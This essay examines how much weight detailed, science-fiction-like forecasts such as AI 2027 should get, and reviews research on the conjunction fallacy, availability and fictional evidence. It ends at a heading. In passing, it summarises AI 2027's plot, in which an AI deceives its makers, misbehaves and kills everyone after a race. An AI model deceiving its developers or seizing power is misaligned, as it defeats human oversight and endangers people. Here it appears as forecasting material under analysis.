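# How much weight to give detailed and science-fiction-like predictions of future technology, in forecasts and in setting priorities

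## What is the dispute about?

In *AI 2027* (2025), Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and colleagues tell a month-by-month story in which artificial intelligence (AI) overtakes human abilities within about three years. They called it a forecast, but some critics called it science fiction. This is part of a wider dispute about how much weight researchers, funders and governments should give to detailed predictions of technologies and disasters that nobody has yet experienced. AI is the main current case, but people have had much the same argument over all-out nuclear war, asteroid impacts, engineered organisms and nanotechnology (the engineering of matter at the scale of molecules).

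The story follows OpenBrain, a fictional company that stands in for the leading American AI developers. OpenBrain trains a series of AI systems, each of which helps to build the next. In February 2027 Chinese spies steal one of them. By March the company has a program that can do any coding task its best engineer can, but faster and more cheaply. By September machines do all of its AI research, at 50 times the earlier pace. A committee of company leaders and political figures then has to choose whether to race on or slow down, and the story splits into two endings. Inference Magazine's *AI 2027*, a review of the story, summarises both. In one, the committee races on to stay ahead of China, and the AI eventually kills everyone. In the other, the committee slows down and spends more on alignment, the work of getting AI systems to pursue the aims that people intend. Humanity survives, most people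 live on a basic income, and power becomes concentrated among those who control the machines.

Five people signed the story, which came out on 3 April 2025. Kokotajlo leads the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. He left the AI company OpenAI in 2024 because he thought it was acting recklessly. Eli Lifland ranks first on the RAND Forecasting Initiative's all-time leaderboard. Thomas Larsen founded the Center for AI Policy, Romeo Dean was a student at Harvard, and Alexander, a well-known blogger, rewrote the others' draft in a livelier style. They wrote one period at a time, in order, and when they reached an ending they threw the draft away and started again. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, or war games, and on comments from more than 100 people.

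The story reached a wide audience for a document of its kind. Pearl (2026), in *Yet Another Piece of AI-Pilled Speculative Fiction Has Gone Dangerously Viral*, notes with some alarm that Vice President JD Vance says he has read the story. A New York Times columnist, in a piece that The Star also ran as *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025), described it as "rigorously researched science fiction" and thought the exercise worthwhile. Ali Farhadi, then head of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, told the columnist that it did not seem to rest on scientific evidence. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, called it a work of fiction, not science.

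These reactions confuse how probable the story is with whether it should change what researchers study and what governments do. Answering the first question does not answer the second, although people on both sides often argue as if it did.

### Scenarios and the claims inside them

A scenario describes one way the future could unfold, with events in order and causes linking them. A forecast is a claim about the future that has a probability attached and is precise enough to score later. By these definitions, AI 2027 is a scenario that contains many forecasts, or near-forecasts, but gives no single probability for the whole. Anyone can check its dates and quantities, and Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) have begun to do so in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. They put measurable progress at about 65 per cent of the pace in the story, a figure they later raised to about 75.

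A person's credence in a claim is the probability they give it, and it matters a good deal which claim is meant. In 2024 Kokotajlo told a New York Times columnist that he saw a 70 per cent chance of AI destroying or catastrophically harming humanity. A year later, in an interview with the journalist Jasmine Sun for *forecasts vs. fiction (ft. daniel kokotajlo)* (2025), he called the probability of the scenario happening exactly as written "extremely small". These estimates are consistent because the first is for a headline claim, the general outcome that a scenario illustrates, while the second is for that outcome together with every turn of the plot.

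In the story, Vance wins the 2028 presidential election. Kokotajlo told Sun that the team had asked people in Washington, found that nobody knew, and gone with the best guess. If somebody else wins, the scenario as written will be false, but its warning about AI will be no weaker. Other details matter more. The plot depends on AI coders speeding up AI research fivefold, while Inference Magazine's reviewer expects a speedup of between 20 per cent and threefold. If the reviewer is right, the later events would happen much later, if they happen at all.

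Dates can be misread in a similar way. When the story appeared, Kokotajlo said in an interview that the group predicted AI better than humans at everything "by the end of 2027 or so". In November 2025 Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note to their website clarifying that 2027 had been their mode, the single most likely year, while their medians, the dates by which they thought the event as likely as not to have happened, were somewhat later. If 2027 has a 15 per cent chance and no other year has more than 12, for example, 2027 is the mode even though the odds are more than five to one against it. The group had also cautioned in the story that their guesses up to the end of 2026 were much better grounded than the rest, and that the leap they set in 2027 might go up to about five times slower or faster.

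The darker ending is an existential risk. The term covers human extinction and any other permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects, such as a worldwide tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow.

### Forecasts, plans and novels

Kokotajlo told Sun that most fiction is meant to entertain or to prove a point, while scenario forecasts like his are attempts to guess what will actually happen. He recalled a workshop at AI Impacts, a small research group, where the organisers asked everyone to write a short story about the future of AI. Some participants, including Kokotajlo, started from the present day and attached dates to events, while others invented a character and described an ordinary day in 2035. He granted that AI 2027 is entertaining, since Alexander rewrote it several times to make it so, but said that its events were the team's best guess.

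Pearl, who once published a book of hypothetical scenarios, says that people who write speculative stories start with an apocalyptic ending, work backwards, and include only the steps that lead there. Inference Magazine's reviewer similarly suspected that the plot of Kokotajlo and colleagues' scenario was a rationalisation built back from a conclusion. Kokotajlo and colleagues say that they were not trying to reach any particular ending. That fits their account of the first ending they wrote, in which everyone dies, but it fits the second less well, because they wrote that one to show a more hopeful outcome. Readers cannot tell from a finished text which way its author worked, so they can only test the forecast by comparing its dated claims with events.

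Governments and companies also use scenarios that are not meant as predictions. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) describes five futures for British officials to test their policies against. For the original set, in 2023, the office picked five important uncertainties, such as how capable AI would become, and gave each two extreme outcomes, which made 32 combinations. It removed the incoherent ones, leaving 13, and experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative. Because the scenarios are for testing policies, the office leaves out any effects of British policy. It also declines to estimate how likely each scenario is.

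This is a planning scenario. *Scenario planning for AI x-risk*, from the research group Convergence Analysis, presents scenario planning as a complement to forecasting, used to compare strategies across several plausible futures when nobody can predict which will come. The fifth British scenario, Take-Off, has much in common with AI 2027: rapid progress, a race, and AI systems that do not behave as intended. Kokotajlo offers AI 2027 as a best guess, while the British office offers Take-Off as a test, so the same event could count against AI 2027 without counting against Take-Off.

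The two kinds can mix. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, which appeared in July 2026, describes an agreement between the United States and China that delays superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, until 2040. In their announcement, also titled *AI 2040*, Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) explained that this is what they think should happen, not what they think will. Yet they do predict what would follow if governments adopted the plan. They tell it as a story because of a practice they call scenario scrutiny, which the AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* describes. It involves trying to write a plausible sequence of events in which a proposal makes the world better, and seeing where the attempt runs into difficulty.

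### The arithmetic of several steps

Every scenario is a conjunction, a claim that several things will all happen. By the conjunction rule, it cannot be more probable than any one of its parts, since every future in which A and B both happen is also a future in which A happens. Adding an event to a scenario can therefore only lower its probability or leave it unchanged. For the same reason, a headline claim is always at least as probable as a scenario that illustrates it, and usually far more probable, because other routes may lead to the same outcome.

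The chain rule gives the size of the drop:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A)

P(A) is the probability of A, and P(B given A) is a conditional probability, the probability of B given that A has occurred. For a longer story, we multiply by the probability of each further step, given that all the earlier ones have occurred. Suppose a story has five steps, and each has an 80 per cent chance once the earlier ones have happened. The probability that every step so far has happened falls from 80 per cent after the first step to 64, 51, 41 and finally 33 per cent. This story is therefore more likely to fail than to come true, even though each step is likely. If each step had a 90 per cent chance instead, the whole story would have a 59 per cent chance.

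Marcus applied this arithmetic to AI 2027. He supposed that the darker ending needed eight things to happen and gave each a 5 per cent chance, which he thought generous. For simplicity, he assumed they were independent, meaning that one coming true would not change the chances of the rest. The product is about 4 in 100 billion, and he concluded that the chance of events going as described was indistinguishable from zero. If he had given each of the eight an 80 per cent chance, the product would have been about 17 per cent. Kokotajlo accepts the rule, and told Sun that a story gets less likely with every claim one adds. The open questions are which numbers belong in the calculation and what a small answer means for the headline claim.

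### Probability and priority

Prioritisation means deciding which problems get money, researchers' time and lawmakers' attention first when there is not enough for all of them. That decision depends partly on how likely a problem is, but also on how bad the outcome would be, whether anyone can do anything about it now, and what else the same effort could achieve. For example, a family that thinks a house fire very unlikely still buys insurance. No government has a budget for the sun burning out, even though astronomers are quite sure it will happen one day.

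The dispute over AI 2027 shows that people can judge a scenario's likelihood separately from how much it should influence priorities. Marcus, who put the story's chances near zero, also wrote that human-level AI might arrive within ten years, that the world is not ready for it, and that the United States should legislate on the risks of AI. The British office gives no probabilities but still wants departments to plan with its scenarios. Kokotajlo and colleagues, who think their headline claim is likely, said explicitly that AI 2027 was not a recommendation. They published their recommendation fifteen months later as a separate scenario.

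### The case on each side

Those who would give such stories little weight argue that vividness distorts judgement and that this does harm. Readers tend to find a detailed story more believable than a bare claim, although by the conjunction rule adding details can never make a claim more probable. Pearl told readers not to base decisions on his hypotheticals, and people still came to him for advice. That is one writer's experience, but he also points to a story about mass unemployment among office workers that moved share prices, and another about a Europe left behind in AI that members of the European Parliament have read.

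A scenario can also come to be treated as evidence for itself. *The Day After 2* (Lawson, 2026) traces this through thirty years of American debate about catastrophic cyberattacks. Serious people rehearse a disaster, journalists report the rehearsal, and everyone else takes the worry of serious people as a reason to worry too. Scenarios also draw money and attention away from other work. Marcus thinks that alarm over an imminent superintelligence pushes governments towards short-term measures such as export controls and away from long-term research into safer kinds of AI. He adds that the alarm helps the companies it is meant to restrain, since they raise money on the belief that such machines are near.

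The opposing argument is that people can prepare for an unprecedented danger only if they imagine it first. Most dangers have a base rate, a count of how often such events have happened in comparable past cases, but something that has never happened does not. On this view, people who wait for the usual kind of evidence are choosing to be surprised. Kokotajlo and colleagues compare their task to predicting the course of a third world war. They call it impossible but still worth attempting, as the US military does for a war over Taiwan. Carpenter (2026), in *We Don’t Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, points out that the US government has for years required insurers to put a price on hypothetical terrorist attacks, and wants the same exercise for the most severe AI risks.

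Defenders also say that working through a story turns up things that abstract argument misses. Kokotajlo's favourite example comes from a war game in which a player proposed that advanced AI might design a reliable lie detector. The other players saw that rival governments could then check each other's honesty about a treaty, and that a president could test the loyalty of his own staff. In the game, the tests set off a coup and a countercoup. The example doesn't show that such a device is likely, but it gives people who think about treaties a possibility to examine that, by Kokotajlo's account, his team had not considered.

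Kokotajlo partly conceded the charge that stories like his speed up the race they warn against. He expected AI companies to cite AI 2027 to investors and as an excuse for cutting corners on safety, and said the thought kept him up at night a bit. But he believed the companies would find some other excuse without it. Keeping quiet seemed to him like sitting on a bus heading for a cliff and telling the other passengers not to mention it, in case the driver speeds up.

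## Why do detailed scenarios seem more likely than they are?

The evidence that detail makes a story more believable comes mainly from the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), they gave dozens of problems to more than 3,000 people, who very often committed the conjunction fallacy, the mistake of judging two things more likely to be true together than one of them is on its own. Most of the problems concerned strangers' jobs, patients' symptoms or games of chance, but in one set people had to forecast events in the following year, and those problems are the most similar to the scenarios in dispute here.

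### The forecasting experiments

In April 1982 Tversky and Kahneman asked 245 students at the University of British Columbia how likely various events were to happen in 1983. Half judged the chance of a flood somewhere in North America that would drown more than 1,000 people. The other half judged the chance of an earthquake in California that would cause a flood with the same death toll. By the conjunction rule, the second event cannot be more probable than the first.

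In July they tried the same design on 115 participants in a forecasting congress in Istanbul. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group judged the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983, and another judged the chance of both that suspension and a Soviet invasion of Poland. Another question asked about a 30 per cent drop in American oil consumption, either alone or together with a dramatic rise in oil prices.

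| Outcome | Who judged it | Outcome alone | Outcome with a cause added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flood that drowns more than 1,000 | Students | 2.2% | 3.1% (earthquake) |
| Break in US-Soviet relations | Forecasters | 0.14% | 0.47% (invasion of Poland) |
| 30% drop in US oil consumption | Forecasters | 0.22% | 0.36% (rise in oil prices) |

The figures are geometric means (the nth root of the product of n people's answers). The scale ran from less than 0.01 per cent to 50 per cent or more, so a few very high answers would dominate an ordinary average. All three differences were statistically significant.

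In the Poland case, the two groups' estimates differ by a factor of more than three, and the real inconsistency is probably larger, because relations could also have broken down without an invasion. If the forecasters who gave 0.47 per cent for the two events together believed that half of all breaks in relations would involve an invasion, they should have given 0.94 per cent for a break of any kind, nearly seven times the other group's estimate.

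None of these events happened in 1983, but that hardly helps to decide which group's estimates were more accurate, since both groups thought the events very unlikely. The experiment shows only that the two sets of estimates are inconsistent. Mentioning an invasion of Poland may have led one group to overestimate the chance of a diplomatic break, or the other group may have underestimated it because they had not thought of an invasion.

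### Resemblance and cause

Tversky and Kahneman proposed two explanations. The first is that people judge how probable something is by how well it matches a picture they already have in mind, a habit psychologists call the representativeness heuristic. Their best-known problem describes Linda, an outspoken woman of 31 who studied philosophy, worried about discrimination as a student and took part in anti-nuclear protests. When 142 students were asked whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement, 85 per cent chose the second.

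Another group of students had ranked a longer list of descriptions by how closely Linda resembled a typical member of each class. Most ranked feminists above feminist bank tellers, and feminist bank tellers above bank tellers. When other people ranked the same list by probability, the average order was almost identical. When the researchers left out the character sketch and said only that Linda was a 31-year-old woman, nearly everybody obeyed the conjunction rule. So the error depends on how well the added detail matches what people have read about her.

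Expert knowledge did little to prevent the fallacy. Tversky and Kahneman asked practising physicians about patients such as a woman with a blood clot in her lungs, which typically causes shortness of breath but very rarely partial paralysis. On average, 91 per cent ranked the rare symptom and a common one together as more likely than the rare symptom alone. Training in statistics helped only when the comparison was obvious. Doctoral students in decision science did about as badly as undergraduates when the two key statements about Linda were in a list of eight. When graduate students who had taken several statistics courses rated just the two statements, 36 per cent committed the fallacy.

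The second explanation is that people see one event as a cause of the other. An invasion of Poland would be a good reason for breaking off relations, even though it doesn't resemble anything in particular. Someone who reads the two events together naturally asks how likely the break would be if the invasion happened, and might well answer 50 per cent. But the probability that both events happen cannot exceed the probability of the invasion, which may be tiny.

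Tversky and Kahneman described a man, Mr F., picked at random from a health survey of adult men. They asked whether it was more probable that he had had a heart attack, or that he had had a heart attack and was over 55. Among students without statistical training, 58 per cent wrongly chose the second. In another version, the age belonged to a different man, Mr G., picked separately from the same survey. Each fact was as probable as before, but the age no longer helped to explain the heart attack, and the error rate fell to 29 per cent.

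When students estimated what percentage of men over 55 had had a heart attack, their average answer was 59 per cent. Students who committed the fallacy on a percentage version of the original problem estimated, on average, that 45 per cent of men were both over 55 and heart-attack victims. The lower figure suggests that people do not simply swap one question for the other. Tversky and Kahneman concluded that the conditional probability acts as an anchor, a starting figure from which people adjust too little.

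Adding a motive makes a scenario seem more likely, as adding a cause does. In one problem, the police were investigating a businessman with a conviction for smuggling, and students ranked the possible findings by likelihood. Only 23 per cent thought it more likely that he had killed an employee than that he was a drug addict. When the statement added that he had killed the employee to stop him talking to the police, the figure rose to 50 per cent, even though this version excludes killings for revenge or in self-defence. A motive raised the judged probability most when it was plausible but people did not think of it unprompted. That may be why the effect was smaller for the oil question than for the Polish one, since anyone who imagines a collapse in oil consumption is probably already thinking of high prices.

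Long scenarios contain many events that help to explain later ones. In AI 2027, the theft of an AI system by Chinese spies helps to explain why an American committee might decide to keep racing. A reader can find the committee's reasoning believable without asking how likely the theft was.

### Events that are easy to imagine

Merely imagining an event can make it seem more likely. Before the 1976 American presidential election, Carroll (1978), in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, had 97 students imagine the result. Those who pictured Jimmy Carter winning gave him a better chance than those who pictured Gerald Ford winning. Earlier researchers had found that people rate an event as more likely after explaining how it might happen, and thought the chain of reasons people construct was the cause. Carroll offered a simpler explanation, the availability heuristic.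 People judge how likely an event is partly by how easily it comes to mind, and an event they have just pictured comes to mind easily.

Tversky and Kahneman found the same habit when they asked students about words. One group estimated that four pages of a novel would contain about 13 seven-letter words ending in "ing", while another estimated about 5 seven-letter words with "n" as the sixth letter. Every word of the first kind is also of the second kind, but words ending in "ing" are much easier to think of.

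Later experiments extended Carroll's result to events in people's own lives. Gregory, Cialdini and Carpenter (1982) found that people who imagined winning a contest, or being arrested for a crime, then thought it was more likely to happen to them. Homeowners who pictured themselves enjoying cable television were also more likely to subscribe later.

An event can also seem less likely because it is hard to imagine. When psychologists asked students to imagine catching a disease with vague, hard-to-picture symptoms, the students thought themselves less likely to catch it. People may therefore underestimate dangers that are hard to picture, just as they overestimate vivid ones. For example, a slow loss of human control spread over thousands of small decisions is harder to picture than an AI system that steals money or launches missiles, but that isn't evidence that it won't happen.

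### Chains and outcomes with many routes

Even without a vivid story, people tend to overestimate the chance that every step in a chain of likely steps will happen. Maya Bar-Hillel (1973) offered people bets on drawing coloured marbles from bags, with each marble going back before the next draw. One bet paid out for drawing red seven times in a row from a bag that was 90 per cent red. Another paid out for drawing red at least once in seven tries from a bag that was 10 per cent red. People tended to prefer the first, although it wins about 48 per cent of the time and the second about 52 per cent.

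The first bet is a conjunction. The second is a disjunction, a claim that at least one of several things will happen, so it is at least as probable as each of its parts. In both cases people seem to start from the chance of a single draw and adjust too little. They overestimate the chance of seven reds in a row because nine in ten sounds high, and underestimate the chance of at least one success in seven draws because one in ten sounds low.

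Detailed scenarios can lead people to overestimate the chance that a whole series of events will happen, and to underestimate the chance that at least one of many possible events will. Tversky and Kahneman noted that a plan succeeds through a series of likely steps but can fail in many ways that are each unlikely. Someone who imagines the plan step by step will tend to overestimate its chance of success, because no single story includes all the ways it could go wrong. Many technological disasters can also happen in many ways. A reactor, for example, can melt down through any of a hundred combinations of faults. Someone who works through one combination in detail may overestimate the chance of that combination and still underestimate the chance of a meltdown.

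Support theory puts this tendency into a formula. Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, proposed that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so that two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. Each description has some amount of support, meaning the strength of the evidence that comes to mind for it. When people weigh a hypothesis A against its alternative B, the probability they give to A is

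P(A rather than B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

where s stands for support. Now suppose that A can happen in two separate ways, A1 and A2. According to the theory, the support for A is at most the support for the two ways added together:

s(A) ≤ s(A1) + s(A2)

Listing the ways something can happen, which psychologists call unpacking, reminds people of possibilities they had overlooked and makes others more prominent. Suppose a reader has one unit of support for a catastrophe caused by an engineered organism and nine against it, and so gives it a probability of 10 per cent. If a question then mentions laboratory accidents and deliberate attacks separately, and each gets one unit of support, the probability rises to 2/11, or about 18 per cent, even though the reader has learned nothing new about biology. When Tversky and Koehler asked people about causes of death, their estimates for heart disease,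 cancer and other natural causes, taken separately, added up to more than their estimate for natural causes as a whole.

The theory does not determine which answer is more accurate. A forecaster who had forgotten about Poland may have been right to raise the chance of a diplomatic break when reminded of it. Similarly, a reader of AI 2027 might reasonably become more confident in its headline claim because the story showed them a route they had missed. But they should not treat that route as the main one just because they have read about it.

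They should also unpack the ways the predicted outcome might not happen. A story about catastrophe lists ways things could go wrong but seldom gives the same space to ways they could turn out fine, such as a technical obstacle, a shortage of electricity, a new law or a company that decides the risk is too great. By the formula, listing only the dangers raises the judged probability of disaster, and listing only the obstacles lowers it.

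### The dispute with Gigerenzer

In *How to Make Cognitive Illusions Disappear* (1991), the German psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer denied that the answers about Linda were errors. He pointed out that statisticians disagree about what probability is. Frequentists, whom he described as the dominant school, use the word only for how often something happens in a long series of similar cases. The question about Linda concerns a single woman, so on their view probability theory doesn't apply to it, and no answer can violate the theory's rules.

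A strict frequentist who makes this objection would also have to refuse to give AI 2027 any probability, high or low. The objection also doesn't fit all the evidence. In one experiment, Tversky and Kahneman offered students $25 if a sequence of their choice turned up within 20 rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones. One sequence was red, green, red, red, red. Another was the same with an extra green at the front, so it could never turn up without the shorter one. Of the 125 students who played for real money, 65 per cent chose the longer sequence, apparently because its mix of colours looked more like the die. Frequentists do assign probabilities to die rolls, because they are repeatable, and the question never used the word "probable".

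Gigerenzer also argued that the error largely goes away when people count cases. Klaus Fiedler (1988) had groups rank statements about Linda by probability, and 91 per cent of one group and 83 per cent of another broke the conjunction rule. When the question was how many women like Linda, out of 100 or some other number, fitted each description, the rates were 22 and 17 per cent. Gigerenzer argued that if people judged by resemblance, changing the question should make no difference, because Linda resembles a feminist just as much either way.

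Tversky and Kahneman had themselves reported a similar effect in 1983. In the heart-attack problem, the error rate was 65 per cent when students estimated percentages and 25 per cent when they estimated how many of 100 men fitted each description. Tversky and Kahneman thought that counting people makes it easier to see that one group is part of the other. Collins, in *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*, compares the two sides' papers and finds that they largely agreed about the effect of frequencies, although their tone suggests otherwise.

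For their 1996 reply, Kahneman and Tversky asked Stanford University students to estimate how many of 1,000 women like Linda were bank tellers, how many were bank tellers and active feminists, or both. Of the students who estimated both numbers, 64 per cent obeyed the conjunction rule. But when separate groups estimated one number each, the estimates for feminist bank tellers were significantly higher than those for bank tellers. Counting helped people correct themselves when they could compare the two numbers, but it did not stop them from judging by resemblance.

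Gigerenzer responded that no individual in the separate groups had contradicted themselves. Kahneman and Tversky compared this to saying that a trial cannot show one drug to be better than another because no patient took both. Collins sides with Kahneman and Tversky on this point. Their test with separate groups is clearly the more relevant one for scenarios, because people who read a published scenario see the detailed story by itself, and hardly anyone first writes down a probability for the bare headline claim.

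Gigerenzer's colleague Ralph Hertwig suspected that the word "and" caused the effect. Somebody who invites "friends and colleagues" to a party invites everyone in either group, so a student might take "bank tellers and active feminists" to mean all bank tellers plus all active feminists. Hertwig tested this in Munich by asking groups of 30 students to estimate how many people out of 1,000 fit a description. The average was 132 for bank tellers and 337 for "bank tellers and active feminists", but only 125 for bank tellers "who are" active in the feminist movement, so the effect disappeared with the clearer wording.

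Hertwig and Kahneman then agreed to run new experiments together, with Barbara Mellers as arbiter. *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* (Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman, 2001) compared several phrases, including "and are", which Hertwig expected to remove the ambiguity. The experiments also varied the number of filler items, which were other occupations or activities that participants had to estimate at the same time. *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias* (Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) repeated the version without fillers on 1,032 people, following a plan published in advance. The table gives the average estimates out of 100 women like Linda.

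| Description | 2001, one filler | 2001, no filler | 2001, five fillers | 2021, no filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank tellers | 24.6 | 21.4 | 14.3 | 9.9 |
| Bank tellers "and" feminists | 39.9 | 30.4 | 26.4 | 18.8 |
| Bank tellers "and are" feminists | 40.2 | 21.8 | 22.8 | 19.6 |

The 2001 results partly supported both sides. Hertwig's clearer phrase removed the effect when participants saw no filler items, but not when they did. In the larger study, the effect appeared with both phrases and there was no sign that the wording mattered, which counts against ambiguity as the main explanation.

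But it only partly vindicated Kahneman. Mellers and colleagues had also used a second character, James, a rebellious son of bohemian artists, and had found the effect for him in only some conditions. In 2021 the effect was absent for James. On average people estimated that 18 in 100 men like him were Republicans and 15 were Republicans and artists, so they correctly gave the more detailed description the lower number. A detail that suits the character doesn't always make a description more believable, and nobody has a reliable rule for when it will.

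The Linda result itself is reliable. In *Twin-2K-500*, Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) asked 2,058 Americans the Linda question, among others. On a six-point likelihood scale, the average rating was 2.43 for Linda being a bank teller and 3.38 for her being a feminist bank teller. The difference appeared again when the same people answered the question some weeks later.

Knowing the answer to the famous puzzle may not help much with an unfamiliar one. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) describes a test of Jev, an AI model for making decisions. Jev chose the right answer in all 500 trials of the original puzzle, but the wrong answer in all 500 trials of an edited version that, like the original, asked about an occupation with and without membership of an activist group. Jev may have learned the puzzle's answer without learning to apply the rule.

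### What this means for long-range forecasts

Tversky and Kahneman thought scenarios were useful for stimulating the imagination, showing that an outcome is feasible and setting bounds on its probability. But they warned against using a scenario as the main way to estimate how likely something is.

Eliezer Yudkowsky is one of the best-known people to warn that AI could destroy humanity. In *Burdensome Details* (2007), he advises people who discuss the future to treat each added detail as a burden and ask what evidence supports that detail in particular. He imagines a futurist who describes a slide into war with nanotechnology after China refuses to abide by an arms-control agreement. The futurist would need evidence that the country will be China. This advice is consistent with Yudkowsky's warning about AI because it applies to the exact route to a disaster, not to the general claim that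 one could happen.

Morgan and Keith (2008) applied the same psychology to energy policy in *Improving the Way We Think About Projecting Future Energy Use and Emissions of Carbon Dioxide*. Climate analysts often work with a few storylines, each of which describes decades of population growth, trade and technology and ends in a path for emissions. They usually don't assign probabilities to the storylines. These are meant to widen people's sense of what could happen, but Morgan and Keith argued that they are more likely to narrow it. The more detailed a storyline is, the more probable it seems to most people, and the harder they find it to think of other ways to reach the same level of emissions. As a result, they become too confident about the range of possible outcomes.

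A planner who doesn't believe that any one scenario will come true, and gives them all modest credence, might still forget the possibilities between and beyond them. The British government's five AI scenarios are open to this criticism. Experts chose them for variety, but they leave out eight of the thirteen coherent combinations.

These experiments don't show that readers overrate AI 2027 or any other particular scenario. Tversky and Kahneman said they had constructed their problems to produce errors, so the error rates don't tell us how often people make such mistakes in ordinary life. The forecasting questions were about a sentence long and looked one year ahead, so we can't assume that the factor of three from the Polish question applies to a story that covers several years of events. A long story also gives readers more to disbelieve. When two details clashed, as with a man who was bored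 by music and played jazz as a hobby, people correctly rated the combination as less likely than either part.

The experiments compare people's judgements with each other, not with what actually happens. A reader might find AI 2027 more convincing than its headline claim alone and still underestimate how likely both are. To show that someone overestimates the scenario's likelihood, a critic needs evidence about AI, such as how much automated coding speeds up research. The experiments only give readers a reason to distrust their first impression of that likelihood.

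People may also want detail for reasons other than probability. Tversky and Kahneman point out that a forecast of inflation between 6 and 9 per cent may be more useful than one of between 3 and 12, because it is more informative if correct, even though it is less likely to be right. A scenario that names months and quantities is also more useful, because critics can find out sooner where it went wrong. It is a mistake to treat this usefulness, or the appeal of a good story, as a sign that the forecast is probable.

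Small changes in the question made a large difference to how well people did. In the heart-attack problem, counting men instead of estimating percentages had helped a lot. Asking first what share of the men were over 55 also helped, cutting the error rate from 65 to 31 per cent on its own and to 11 per cent when combined with counting.

A reader of AI 2027 could apply this method by imagining 100 futures that start from today. They would estimate in how many of them spies steal a leading AI system, then in how many AI coders speed up research fivefold, and then in how many both happen. This keeps the reader from judging the two events together to be more likely than either one alone. The separate estimates may still be poor, and Yudkowsky has warned of a "multiple-stage fallacy", in which people split a claim into so many steps, with such badly chosen probabilities, that almost any claim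 would seem improbable.

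## Does resemblance to science fiction count against a prediction?

Readers often compare a scenario like AI 2027 with films and novels. Some find it easier to believe because they have seen something similar on screen, and others dismiss it for the same reason. Resemblance to fiction is weak evidence in either direction, although AI is an unusual case because stories about AI may affect how real AI systems behave.

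### Arguing from stories

Yudkowsky described the first mistake in *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007). More than half the time, when he brought up advanced AI, people mentioned the *Terminator* films, *The Matrix* or Isaac Asimov's robots. They reasoned as if the films were history, even though they didn't believe they were true. For example, someone would hear "suppose we build a very smart AI" and ask whether that hadn't led to nuclear war in *The Terminator*.

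Historians can study real events, whereas a screenwriter chooses the events in a film. We can therefore learn very little about robots from a thousand films about robot revolts, though we can learn what screenwriters and audiences like.

Yudkowsky caught himself making the same mistake. In a discussion about whether linking brains to computers would make people much cleverer, somebody said that the novelist Vernor Vinge didn't seem to think so, since the most advanced traveller in *Marooned in Realtime* isn't very powerful. Yudkowsky objected that the character had lost most of his hardware, then realised that neither the character nor the hardware existed. Vinge may have had an opinion about brain implants, and it might be worth something, but he could also have weakened the character because the plot needed it.

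Storytellers also have to settle things that nobody knows, because an author can't write "I don't know" in place of the next event. Yudkowsky illustrated this with a parody in which a hero who boards an alien spacecraft is carrying a titanium sword with 30 per cent probability, a crowbar with 20 per cent and a black discus with 45 per cent. Few people would read a novel written this way, but an honest forecast looks something like it.

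AI 2027 has the same limitation, which Kokotajlo and his co-authors accepted in a reply to critics. They discussed another writer's version, in which a stock market crash, a conflict over Taiwan and public protests delay the leap in AI into the next decade, and agreed that this could happen. They explained that if a crash, a war and serious unrest each have a 30 per cent chance, the scenario includes none of them because each is unlikely. But at least one of them will probably happen. If the three are independent, the chance is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66 per cent. An author who always picks the most likely next event will therefore leave out interruptions that a forecaster should expect.

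Yudkowsky worried most that other people's stories stop us from using our own imagination. He explained this by measuring evidence in bits, each of which halves the number of possibilities. Singling out one possibility from 2¹⁰⁰ takes 100 bits, and the first 98 narrow the field to four. So nearly all the evidence is needed just to find the few possibilities that deserve attention. Someone who begins by asking whether machines will keep us in capsules, as in The Matrix, has taken a possibility from a scriptwriter without gathering that evidence.

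Films also shape which questions people ask. Someone who starts from *The Terminator* will probably ask who would win a war between people and robots, and is less likely to ask how many kinds of mind an engineer could build or how far the outcome depends on the starting conditions. Journalists used to ask Yudkowsky whether the future would be like *2001* or *A.I.*, as if those were the only options.

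A reader can treat AI 2027 in the same way. The committee in the story votes to keep racing. The authors may have good reasons for expecting such a vote, and a reader should weigh those reasons, but the vote in the story is not itself evidence of how a real committee would vote.

### Dull disasters

The philosopher Nick Bostrom described what he called good-story bias in *Existential Risks* (2002). If our sense of what is realistic comes partly from films and novels, we will overestimate dangers that make good plots and think the boring ones far-fetched. Bostrom asked readers when they had last seen a film in which humanity suddenly goes extinct, with no warning and no other civilisation to take its place. That may be much more probable than a robot invasion that human heroes defeat, but it would be less entertaining to watch. To correct for the bias, he suggested raising our credence in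 boring hypotheses and lowering it in dramatic ones. This would shift probability towards existential risks that are hard to turn into a story, and might also raise the total probability of existential risk.

Bostrom offered the bias as a supposition, not a finding, and he called the research on how people misjudge risks ambiguous. It is also unclear whether correcting for the bias should raise the total probability of disaster. Screenwriters also neglect futures in which a feared technology turns out to be a mild disappointment, which may be the dullest of all. The correction lowers the probability of dramatic disasters, but it doesn't settle how much of that probability should go to quiet disasters and how much to no disaster.

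AI 2027 includes spies, a divided committee and an AI that deceives its makers. A reader who accepts Bostrom's argument should trust that plot a little less because it makes a good story, and should spend some time considering less dramatic versions.

### Dismissing a claim because it sounds like fiction

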